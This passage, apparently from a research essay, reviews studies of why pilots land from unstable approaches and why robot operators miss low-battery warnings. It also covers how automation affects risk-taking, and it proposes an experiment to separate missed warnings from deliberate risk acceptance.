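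The percentages depend on what counts as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around when an approach breaks a single criterion, but one US government monitoring programme counts an approach as unstable only if it breaks more than two, so compliance with the airlines' rule may be even lower than the monitoring suggests. Blajev and Curtis did hear privately of a couple of airlines with much higher compliance, close to 100 percent.

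### What crews thought the risk was

Blajev and Curtis drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots, who described their most recent go-around or their most recent landing from an unstable approach. About half had experienced both within five years, and the researchers chose at random which one each of these pilots would describe. Their average answers were:

| | Described a go-around | Described an unstable landing |
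|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's policy (1 to 6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Felt influenced by peer or professional pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for unstable landings | 50% | 45% |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Thought afterwards that the decision was right (1 to 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

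By far the largest difference before the decision is in perceived risk, which suggests that most of these pilots landed because they thought it safe, not because they were willing to take a large risk. They may sometimes have been right, since pilots who described a go-around reported wind shear (20 percent against 13), a wet or otherwise contaminated runway (12 against 6) and a poor view of the ground (19 against 10) more often than those who described a landing. Pilots were randomly assigned which event to describe, but this did not make the events equally dangerous. Pilots may also have remembered an approach as less risky because it ended in a safe landing.

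Pilots in the survey complained that the criteria were unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis also blame the lack of any penalty for ignoring them. These problems may help explain why compliance is low everywhere, but not why a pilot goes around on one occasion and lands on another, since the pilots who went around and those who landed agreed with the policy about equally and had similar expectations of a reprimand.

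In the survey, 23 percent of the go-arounds followed an instability that began below the required height, compared with 15 percent of the unstable landings. This hints that being closer to the runway does not make crews more likely to persist, although late instabilities may be more alarming because they leave less time for correction. All these approaches took place close to the goal, so the 3 percent figure cannot by itself show that closeness is why crews continue.

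### The case for landing anyway

Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, as the Civil Aviation Authority acknowledges. Crews told Blajev and Curtis that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If every crew obeyed the rule, 10,000 approaches would produce 350 to 400 go-arounds for instability. If one in ten were potentially hazardous, that would mean 35 to 40 such outcomes, compared with about one now. Crews might get better at go-arounds with practice, but some go-arounds would replace landings that carried very little risk.

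The authority replies that an uneventful landing is poor evidence of a safe margin. In its data for 2024 and 2025, unstable approaches that were continued were 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, usually a hard or deep landing or a tail strike. The ratio seems to be lower for accidents. Blajev and Curtis report that 48 percent of landings in which the aircraft left the runway followed unstable approaches. If 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, an unstable approach is roughly 20 to 25 times as likely as a stable one to end that way. *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists instability as a factor in 26 percent of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. By the same calculation, an accident is about nine times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one. These figures are rough because the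 accident shares and the rate of unstable approaches come from different sources.

A crew needs to compare landing with going around from the same unstable approach, and none of this evidence quite makes that comparison. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes the go-around as the most fatal phase of flight by a factor of about 50, after adjustment for exposure. That figure can't be compared with the authority's 80 to 100, because it concerns deaths, while the authority's concerns mostly hard landings and scraped tails. The averages also combine approaches that were slightly fast with approaches like the one at Burbank.

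Still, a go-around normally uses only extra fuel and time, because the crew can try again. As with the robot that gets a second attempt, this justifies accepting much less risk than if the first attempt were the only one. The authority lets a captain land from an unstable approach when a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, makes going around more dangerous, but not because of schedule pressure or a lack of confidence in flying a go-around.

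### Whether the criteria are too strict

In *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues tested how much later a crew could safely decide whether to abandon a landing. In their first simulator experiment, 18 airline crews took over an aircraft at 500, 300 or 100 feet. The aircraft was often too fast, too high or off to one side, and the crews had to land regardless of what they thought of the approach. The runway was wet, the air was turbulent and the autopilot was off. The researchers measured where and how hard the aircraft touched down. A second experiment, with 12 crews, added crosswinds, poor visibility and a shorter runway.

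Across the experiments, touchdowns were little worse when the decision height fell from 500 to 300 feet, but significantly worse at 100 feet. The first experiment was somewhat biased towards 300 feet, because crews at that height started with smaller position errors than some crews at 500. The second used the same errors at both heights, so it is the fairer test. Campbell and colleagues recommend that crews check the approach at 1,000 and 500 feet, correct any deviation, and go around if a deviation remains at 300 feet.

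The crews knew they were there to recover from bad approaches, so they were probably readier to do so than a crew at the end of a long day. Simulator experiments of this size also can't detect a small change in the rate of serious accidents. The Civil Aviation Authority is sceptical of lower limits in good weather. It points out that visibility has no direct effect on an aircraft's energy, and warns that a lower check may encourage rushed approaches and leave less time for the go-around.

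### Experiments that pay people to land

Causse, Dehais and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making*, tested whether the unpleasant consequences of a go-around make people land. Twelve volunteers who were not pilots looked at a simplified landing instrument, on which two diamonds showed how far the aircraft was from the correct path, and chose to land or go around. In some trials the right choice was obvious. In the uncertain trials, the diamonds were in borderline positions and a landing had a 50 percent chance of success, although the volunteers did not know the figure.

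In one condition, they learned only whether they had chosen correctly. In the other, they also gained or lost money on paper:

| | Landing would have succeeded | Landing would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to land | +€5 | −€2 |
| Chose to go around | −€5 | −€2 |

With money at stake, the volunteers chose to land in 70 percent of uncertain trials, up from 31 percent. Among six others who did the task in a brain scanner, the rate rose from 46 to 66 percent. *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots*, by Causse and colleagues, reports the same pattern among 19 pilots.

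Causse and colleagues conclude that emotion temporarily impaired rational decision-making. In the scanner, money was associated with more activity in a region linked to emotion and less in one linked to reasoning. But the payments alone could explain the choices. If a landing would fail, attempting it and abandoning it both cost €2, and if it would succeed, landing was €10 better. Someone who cared only about money should therefore have landed every time, however small the chance of success. The volunteers, whom the researchers had also told to consider safety, did not always land. The experiment shows that incentives can strongly affect the decision when the risk is unclear, but not that responding to them is irrational. It also did not vary the distance to the goal.

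Pilots mostly know what the rule requires. In *Impulsivity modulates pilot decision making under uncertainty* (Behrend, Dehais and Koechlin, 2017), 40 pilots from one airline judged 18 approaches on paper. When an approach clearly broke a criterion, 90 percent of answers were to discontinue it. When a value was exactly at the limit, 54 percent were to continue, 35 percent were to discontinue, and the rest were undecided. Compliance in flight is far lower, at 3 percent, though a pilot answering a questionnaire has no time limit and no runway ahead, and may give the answer the airline would like.

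*Une approche neuroscientifique*, a small simulator study from Toulouse, came closer to real conditions. Airline pilots flew to Hamburg with the autopilot available. A strong tailwind led to a runway change that shortened the remaining distance by 25 nautical miles, leaving them too little room to land safely. Half of the pilots at the controls kept trying to land.

### What makes a limit hold

Blajev and Curtis think an automatic system that monitors the approach and warns the crew when it is unstable could be the most effective measure, but they give no measurement of its effect. A warning still leaves the decision to the crew, and the captain at Burbank landed despite repeated alarms. An operator can also weaken an automatic abort beforehand, as the drone pilot did by setting the lost-link timer to nearly the length of the mission.

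A second person may help a pilot decide to abandon a landing. Among pilots who described a go-around, 56 percent remembered someone prompting the crew to make it, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Pilots who landed were also more likely to say that the captain's authority inhibited them from calling for a go-around. But colleagues are more likely to speak up when an approach looks worse, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference. To measure the effect of a prompt, researchers would have to stage identical approaches in a simulator and vary whether the second pilot suggests a go-around.

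The Civil Aviation Authority wants airlines to promise never to penalise crews for going around. This is sensible, but it may change little where so few pilots expect a reprimand.

The best-measured improvement comes from Air Canada, which redesigned both its limits and its procedures. Crews still aim to be stable by 500 feet, but they may continue correcting until a hard limit at 200. The airline reports that unstable approaches continued to landing fell by 74 percent, although the rates it gives, 1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 more recently, imply a fall of 67 percent. Part of the fall could come from the change in limits itself, if approaches that settle between 500 and 200 feet no longer count as violations. That effect can be large. Of 153 landings more than 3,000 feet along the runway, only two were beyond the airline's new touchdown limit.

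Other measures suggest that the flying itself improved. The rate of flying well above the correct path between 1,000 and 200 feet fell from 1.65 to 0.37, and the rate of excessive speed at landing fell from 1.58 to 0.31. But the airline made several changes at once, during the pandemic, and had no comparison group. It is therefore unclear whether crews complied because the limit was more believable, because the new cockpit calls were better, or because there was less air traffic.

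### When the right limit changes with distance

A single limit will be wrong at some distances from the goal if the correct threshold changes along the way. Suppose the robot's operator decides to abort whenever the danger exceeds 7.8 percent per segment, which is right with five segments left. With ten left and a danger of 7 percent, the operator continues, although continuing is worth only 145 units on average and aborting is worth 200. With two left and a danger of 10 percent, the operator aborts, although continuing is worth 243 on average. A limit of 33 percent on the total remaining risk avoids both mistakes if the return is safe. If the return is not safe, the operator can set a different limit for each segment before launch.

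On a landing, the tolerance for error should shrink as the aircraft nears the runway, because the crew has less time to make corrections. An aircraft 25 knots too fast at 1,000 feet may be stable by 300 feet, but a crew that must go around at the first failed check has no chance to correct the speed. A series of checks that ends in a hard limit gives the crew that time, but it also lets them put off the decision. *Go-around Decision Making*, an aviation safety guide, describes crews who tell themselves they will decide later, since they can go around at any point until touchdown. At 200 feet, a crew descending at the fastest permitted rate has 12 seconds left.

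## Not noticing a warning and accepting a risk: people supervising robots

A limit set in advance protects a machine only if the operator notices that the machine has reached it. In experiments with a real ground robot, most operators who were busy at a target missed a low-battery warning and tried to keep the robot there when it should have gone home. This isn't evidence of how much risk they would accept, because they didn't know about the risk, although an observer might mistake their behavior for a high acceptance threshold.

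### Persisting without deciding to

Perseveration means persisting in an activity that no longer fits the situation, often without noticing signs to stop. Neuropsychologists use the term for patients, often with frontal lobe damage, who keep sorting cards by an old rule after the rule has changed. Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues argue in *Momentary lapse of control* that overload, fatigue and stress can briefly produce similar behaviour in healthy pilots and machine operators.

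In attentional tunnelling, a person's attention stays fixed on a single display or task, and they miss other information, including alarms. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, cite French accident investigators who blamed tunnelling for more than 40 percent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes. Investigators rarely know where a pilot was looking, though, so such figures depend heavily on inference.

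People can also perseverate when they know something is wrong. Dehais and colleagues describe an anaesthetic team that could not get a breathing tube into a patient and kept trying for 35 minutes, although they could have opened the windpipe instead. The team must have known their attempts were failing. An operator in this state might describe a warning correctly and still not have weighed the risk.

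Perseveration doesn't require a nearby goal. In 1978 the crew of United Airlines flight 173 postponed their landing because of a faulty landing-gear indicator. They became so absorbed in the problem that they stopped checking the fuel, and the aircraft crashed near Portland airport. The crew were delaying their arrival, so eagerness to arrive cannot explain why they stopped checking the fuel.

A loud alarm does not prove that somebody noticed it either. On Air France flight 447, the co-pilot kept the aircraft climbing steeply through more than 70 audible stall warnings. The flight data would look the same whether he did not take them in or heard them and thought them false.

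Dehais and colleagues distinguish involuntary perseveration from deliberate risk-taking, in which a person understands the situation and carries on. They don't always keep to this distinction. They count the landing experiment as perseveration, although the volunteers were looking at the relevant instrument and could earn money by landing.

### A robot that turned for home

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, recruited 13 staff of a French aerospace institute with experience operating robots. The robot drove outdoors while the operator sat in a closed room, watching a screen that showed a panoramic video, a map and several status panels. The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target with a short message on each side. When the robot came near the target, the operator took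 over with a joystick to read the messages, which required bringing the camera within 1.5 metres.

While the operator was doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event. The robot returned to its automatic mode and set off for base. The screen changed in three places. The battery icon turned orange with the words "Low battery" below it, the mode indicator changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice, and the panel showing the stage of the mission changed to "Back to Base". Operators had practised responding to this fault once during 20 minutes of training, and the experimenters had told them to let the robot return to base immediately.

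Nine of the 13 kept trying to read the target. Moving the joystick gave them back control, but the robot rolled away again whenever they let go. They had about 50 seconds to detect the fault. Afterwards, all nine said the robot's behaviour had surprised them and they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen. The other four said they had noticed the fault quickly and let the robot leave.

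The eye-tracking data are valuable because people who have disobeyed an instruction may prefer to say they missed the alarm. None of the nine looked at the battery display after the fault, while each of the other four looked at it at least once. According to Tessier and Dehais, the nine did not look at the mode indicator or the mission panel either. They spent 95 percent of the time watching the video and looked at about three areas of the screen, compared with 82 percent and eight areas for the other four.

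The heart-rate data are harder to interpret. During the fault, the nine had heart rates about 17 beats per minute above resting, compared with 3 for the other four. Dehais and colleagues think the struggle for control caused stress, which narrowed the operators' attention. But those who let the robot go no longer had to struggle, so they could relax and look around the screen. Their calm may therefore have resulted from noticing the warning. They had also looked at more of the screen before the fault, which suggests their habits differed, though four people are too few to establish this.

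### Taking the video away for one second

If operators miss alarms because they cannot stop focusing on the video, adding another alarm may not help. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tried briefly removing the video instead. They randomly assigned 23 people to two versions of the same mission. Twelve saw the ordinary alerts. For the other 11, the video disappeared for one second when the fault began, and then an explanation of the robot's behaviour appeared in its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation overlaid for another three seconds. The robot stood still during this sequence.

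| After the low-battery event | Ordinary alerts (12 people) | Interrupting display (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept trying to read the target | 8 | 1 |
| Share of time spent on the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas of the screen looked at | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 11 beats per minute | 2 beats per minute |

If the display had no effect, a difference this large in the number who persisted would occur by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. Nine of the 11 looked away from the blank area within a second, five of them to the battery gauge. All 11 said they had noticed the fault and understood what the robot was doing.

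Two thirds of operators persisted when given the ordinary alerts, compared with one of the 11 given the explanation. Most of those who persisted had therefore presumably missed the warning and would have let the robot go if they had understood it. This estimate is very imprecise, because with only 11 operators the result is compatible with up to about 40 percent persisting knowingly.

The one person who persisted despite seeing the explanation continued until the experiment ended, believing that the battery still had enough power. Dehais and colleagues treat this as a limit of the method, since no display can stop an operator who understands it and disagrees. The person made the decision knowingly, but it isn't clear evidence of a high acceptance threshold, because someone who thinks the battery will last may believe that the risk is small. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment with a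 similar display, 2 of 13 pilots continued to land although they were aware of the danger, which is closer to accepting a risk.

Tessier and Dehais report slightly different results for the 11 operators. They say nine let the robot return and two continued, both thinking they had time before the battery ran out. The 2011 paper describes the experiment in more detail and is probably more reliable. In both accounts, most operators let the robot return once they understood why it was leaving.

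The interrupting display removed the video, explained the fault and stopped the robot, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. A spoken message might have worked as well. Operators had also been trained in what to do when the battery was low, so those who let the robot go may have followed that instruction without considering how likely the robot was to run out of power or whether the target was worth the risk. Removing the video could also be dangerous in a moving vehicle, and Dehais and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort when other alerts have failed.

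### Probably one group of operators

The 8 of 12 and 9 of 13 results probably come from the same people, with one added, rather than from two separate experiments. Neither paper mentions shared participants, but adding one person aged 23 to the 2011 control group reproduces both the average age and the spread of ages in the 2012 paper. If that person also persisted, 8 of 12 becomes 9 of 13. The averages for heart rate and gaze also fit. The spread in years of education does not, because the 2012 paper gives a smaller one than this addition would produce.

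Counting these operators once, as 9 of 13, is therefore safer than adding them up as 17 of 25. With so few people, the true share who would miss the warning could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent.

### Whether being near the target mattered

Neither paper compares a warning near the goal with one far from it. The battery always ran low when the operator was beside the target, so operators might have missed the same warning just as often at the start of the mission.

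Operators' attention did narrow before the fault, according to the eye-tracking data. In both groups of the 2011 experiment, operators spent a growing share of their time looking at the video over the first three stages and switched less often between areas of the screen. But their job changed at the same time, from watching the robot drive, to searching, to steering by hand. An operator reading a small sign through a camera has to watch the video, however much of the mission remains.

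In the 2012 paper, Dehais and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to drop a goal the longer and more strongly they have been committed to it. On its own, this doesn't fit what the operators reported, because someone who doesn't know that the battery is low has no reason to drop the goal. Commitment could explain the result only if it kept the operators looking at the video. The paper also mentions a finding that operators with competing goals often miss the first failure of an automated system, which could happen at any stage.

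If nearness to the goal does narrow attention, it could greatly change operators' behaviour without changing their attitude to risk. Suppose operators notice 90 percent of warnings early in a mission and 40 percent near the end, and abort every time they notice one. They will continue after 10 percent of early warnings and 60 percent of late ones. To an investigator who knew only what the robots did, operators would appear to accept the risk six times as often near the end.

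Measuring attention during the mission could reveal this, but an operator's concentration doesn't show whether they will miss a warning. Tessier and Dehais combined gaze and heart-rate measurements into an index of tunnelling and showed the results for two operators, one who missed the warning and one who noticed it. For both, the index had reached its highest level while they were steering by hand, before the battery event. For the operator who noticed the warning, it didn't return to its lowest level until about ten seconds after the struggle with the robot had ended. A system relying on this index would have raised the alarm about both operators.

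### Automation and the feeling of control

An operator who does notice a warning may still respond differently because a machine is doing the work. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, studied this through the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Participants played a computer game in which they inflated balloons. Each pump earned a little money, but they lost that balloon's money if it burst before they stopped.

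In the first of three experiments, 55 students sometimes pressed a key for every pump and sometimes watched the computer inflate the balloon until they told it to stop. On balloons that did not burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with automation. Automation seemed to make them more cautious, though they may have stopped the machine early to allow for their own reaction time. A participant pumping by hand could keep the money by doing nothing, but the automated balloon would eventually burst unless they stopped it.

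In the second experiment, the computer did all the pumping, and the 43 participants had varying control over how it started. At the high level of automation, pumping started automatically. At the medium level, participants started it by pressing a key, but the computer told them which key to press and when. At the low level, the computer chose the key and participants chose when to press it, and with no automation they chose both. Participants reported a weaker sense of agency as automation increased. Average pumps fell from 21.7 at the low level to 20.5 at the high level, and Chen and Zhang conclude that the weaker sense of agency explains the greater caution.

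That conclusion rests on a difference of only 1.2 pumps, or about an eighth of a second, since the balloon received ten pumps a second. Participants who had no starting key to press could have kept a finger ready on the stop key. Participants felt most in control with no automation, yet Chen and Zhang report no significant difference in pumps between this condition and the others. Participants also rated their control after seeing how each balloon turned out, so a good result may have made them feel more in control.

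The third experiment, with 51 participants, varied how reliably a warning appeared. Participants averaged 37.4 pumps when the warning had an 80 percent chance of appearing and 32.5 when it had a 20 percent chance. Chen and Zhang interpret this as greater risk-taking, due partly to a stronger sense of agency. But participants could have pumped more because the more reliable warning made it safer to do so, without becoming more willing to take risks. The warning came when the balloon had received between 45 and 55 percent of the pumps it could take. A warning at pump 30 therefore meant that the balloon would burst somewhere between pumps 55 and 67, and a participant who had learned this could safely go on to 54. The number of burst balloons did not change significantly with reliability, which fits this explanation.

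None of the three experiments measures progress towards a goal. Participants pumping a balloon have no set endpoint to reach, and each pump increases both the money at stake and the chance that the next pump will burst the balloon.

### A streak of good pictures

Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020), in *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems Design*, used a task with a clear end. Students supervised a simulated drone that photographed ten road junctions in order, with up to eight rounds over each. The first picture of a junction was worth 25 units. Each later round had an even chance of raising that value, to 50 units, then 70, then 80 and so on up to 100. After each round the drone had a 2 percent chance of crashing. A crash ended the mission, but the student kept the value of the pictures already taken. If the drone survived all ten junctions, the student earned another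 400 units.

Protte and colleagues calculated that a pilot should stop at 70 units, because another round would add 5 units on average but carry a 2 percent chance of losing a 400-unit drone, an expected loss of 8 units. Of the 105 students, 57 saw the result of each round before deciding on the next. When the picture had reached 70 units in the fewest possible rounds, these students flew at least one more round in 70 of 84 cases. In other situations, they flew beyond the recommended stopping point in 123 of 260 cases. Protte and colleagues attribute the difference to the hot hand fallacy, the belief that a run of successes will continue even though each result is independent.

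The comparison exaggerates the effect of a streak. In all 84 cases the student had reached 70 units and could go too far, but in some of the other 260 the student stopped before 70. A fairer comparison would use only junctions where the student reached 70 after a round that brought no improvement. Also, because the instructions gave the chance of a crash, students who made the supposed mistake were overestimating what they could gain from the next picture, not misjudging the danger.

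Protte and colleagues could have used the task to study progress, but they combined the results from all ten junctions. Separating them would also require a different standard of good play, because a pilot who crashes at the second junction loses the pictures from eight more junctions as well as the drone. At 50 units, another round adds 10 units on average, so it is worthwhile only if the pilot would lose less than 500 units in a crash. The drone and four more junctions are together worth about 501. To get the highest average earnings, a pilot should therefore stop at 50 units over the first six junctions and try for 70 over the last four, so students who took more risk towards the end of the mission may have been playing well.

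An analysis by junction would also have to account for drop-out. More than half of the drones in the group with feedback crashed, and pilots who flew many rounds were more likely to lose theirs. The pilots still flying at the tenth junction would therefore tend to be cautious, which could hide a real increase in boldness. Drop-out can have the opposite effect when pilots turn back early from bad weather, making boldness appear to increase when it has not.

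### Search robots with time running out

Field trials come closer to real missions. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran search missions modelled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots looked for objects in tunnels and caves. Two expert operators each took part in six 30-minute missions with three or four robots. In half of the missions they could direct the robots, and in the other half they could only confirm what the robots had found. The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operators could direct the robots and 81 when they could not. The operators received reminders when 20, 15, 10 and 5 minutes remained.

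Across the 12 missions there were five safety-related events, such as falls and stops to prevent damage. After each event the robot stayed out of action for the rest of the mission, so the recorded stop times show roughly when the events happened. They happened with about 13, 10, 7, 7 and 3 minutes left, all in the second half. Three of the five were in missions where the operator had no control over the robots, so the timing is weak evidence that operators grew more reckless. A likelier reason is that the robots had covered the easier ground by then.

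The latest event did happen in a mission with an operator in control. With less than three minutes left, a robot tried to climb a steep ramp, and a safety observer stopped it before it could fall. To learn about goal proximity from such a case, researchers would need to know whether the operator sent the robot up the ramp, how dangerous the operator thought the climb was, and whether the operator would have done the same 20 minutes earlier.

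Even a deliberate gamble at that point might be sensible. Teams scored points for the objects they found, so losing the robot in the last three minutes could matter very little unless the team needed it for another mission. The operators may also have been bolder because safety observers were there to prevent the worst damage.

The operators' trust in the robots grew over the trials, and after watching the robots explore alone, they said they would intervene less in future. This change occurred from one mission to the next, but it could easily look like an effect of progress within a mission if a study always put the difficult decisions late. Jiang and colleagues found a similar difference between novices and experienced operators, but the failure in each tunnel always happened at the same place, so they could not separate the effect of progress from the effect of the tunnel's difficulty.

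None of these studies compares responses to the same warning early and late in a mission, and they cannot show whether people who approve an AI agent's actions become less careful late in a long task.

### The missing experiment

An experimenter could tell operators the chance of loss at the flooded stretch, after either one segment or nine, to test whether progress changes how much risk they accept. Because every operator would know the risk, this design would not test whether progress makes them miss warnings. Adding the kind of status display that the Toulouse operators overlooked would let the experimenter study both.

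The robot would reach the water after either two or eight of its ten segments. The route would loop around so that the water was equally far from base in both cases, with the same safe way back and the same battery charge. There would be no danger beyond the water. Operators would be reading a sign through the camera when the warning appeared, since they might look at the status panels less during a demanding visual task. Operators who reached the water early would first supervise an unrelated mission, so everyone would have spent the same time at the controls and be about equally tired.

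Operators should have real money at stake on both the robot and the inspection. They should also be free to choose what to do when they see the warning, unlike the Toulouse operators, who were instructed to go home. In every version, the robot would pause at the water for the same length of time and continue only on command, because people may respond differently when it carries on by default.

The experimenter would randomly assign operators to an early or late crossing and to one of three forms of warning. With an ordinary warning, a message would appear on a status panel while the operator was busy with the camera. With an acknowledged warning, the operator would have to explain what the message meant and estimate the chance of loss before choosing. With stated odds, the operator would also see the true chance of loss and confirm that they accepted the figure. Each explanation predicts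 a different pattern:

| What progress changes | Ordinary warning | Acknowledged warning | Acknowledged warning with stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the warning | More continue late | No difference | No difference |
| Belief about the risk | More continue late | More continue late | No difference |
| Willingness to take a known risk | More continue late | More continue late | More continue late |

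Better odds should make no difference anywhere in the table, because the risk ahead is the same after two segments as after eight.

Several causes may operate together, and the sizes of the differences would help separate them. Suppose that early in the mission, 30 percent of operators continue in all three versions. Late in the mission, 70 percent continue with an ordinary warning, 45 percent with an acknowledged warning and 35 percent with stated odds. The gap between early and late shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15 and then to 5. Missed or misunderstood warnings would account for about 25 points and mistaken beliefs about the odds for about 10. The remaining 5 would reflect a greater willingness to take a known risk, either because operators cared more about finishing or because they minded the possible loss less.

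An eye tracker and a follow-up question would help check the result for ordinary warnings. People can look at a message without understanding it, and de Souza and colleagues found that some participants read only the number. The experimenter should therefore ask operators what the warning said right after they choose. The pause at the water may help people notice the warning, so the experiment could underestimate how often they would miss it while the robot was moving.

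Each operator could be tested with an unexpected warning only once, because people who have met one will look out for the next. Detecting a difference between 40 and 60 percent continuing would therefore take about 95 people in each of the six groups, or 570 in all. Showing that the gap between early and late shrinks by 20 points from one form of warning to another would take about twice as many. A simulated robot would make those numbers more practical. Operators who had acknowledged the warning could then face further crossings at different stated risks, so that the experimenter could find their thresholds. If the thresholds rose with progress, the experimenter would still need routes of different lengths to tell whether the work already done or the distance left was responsible.
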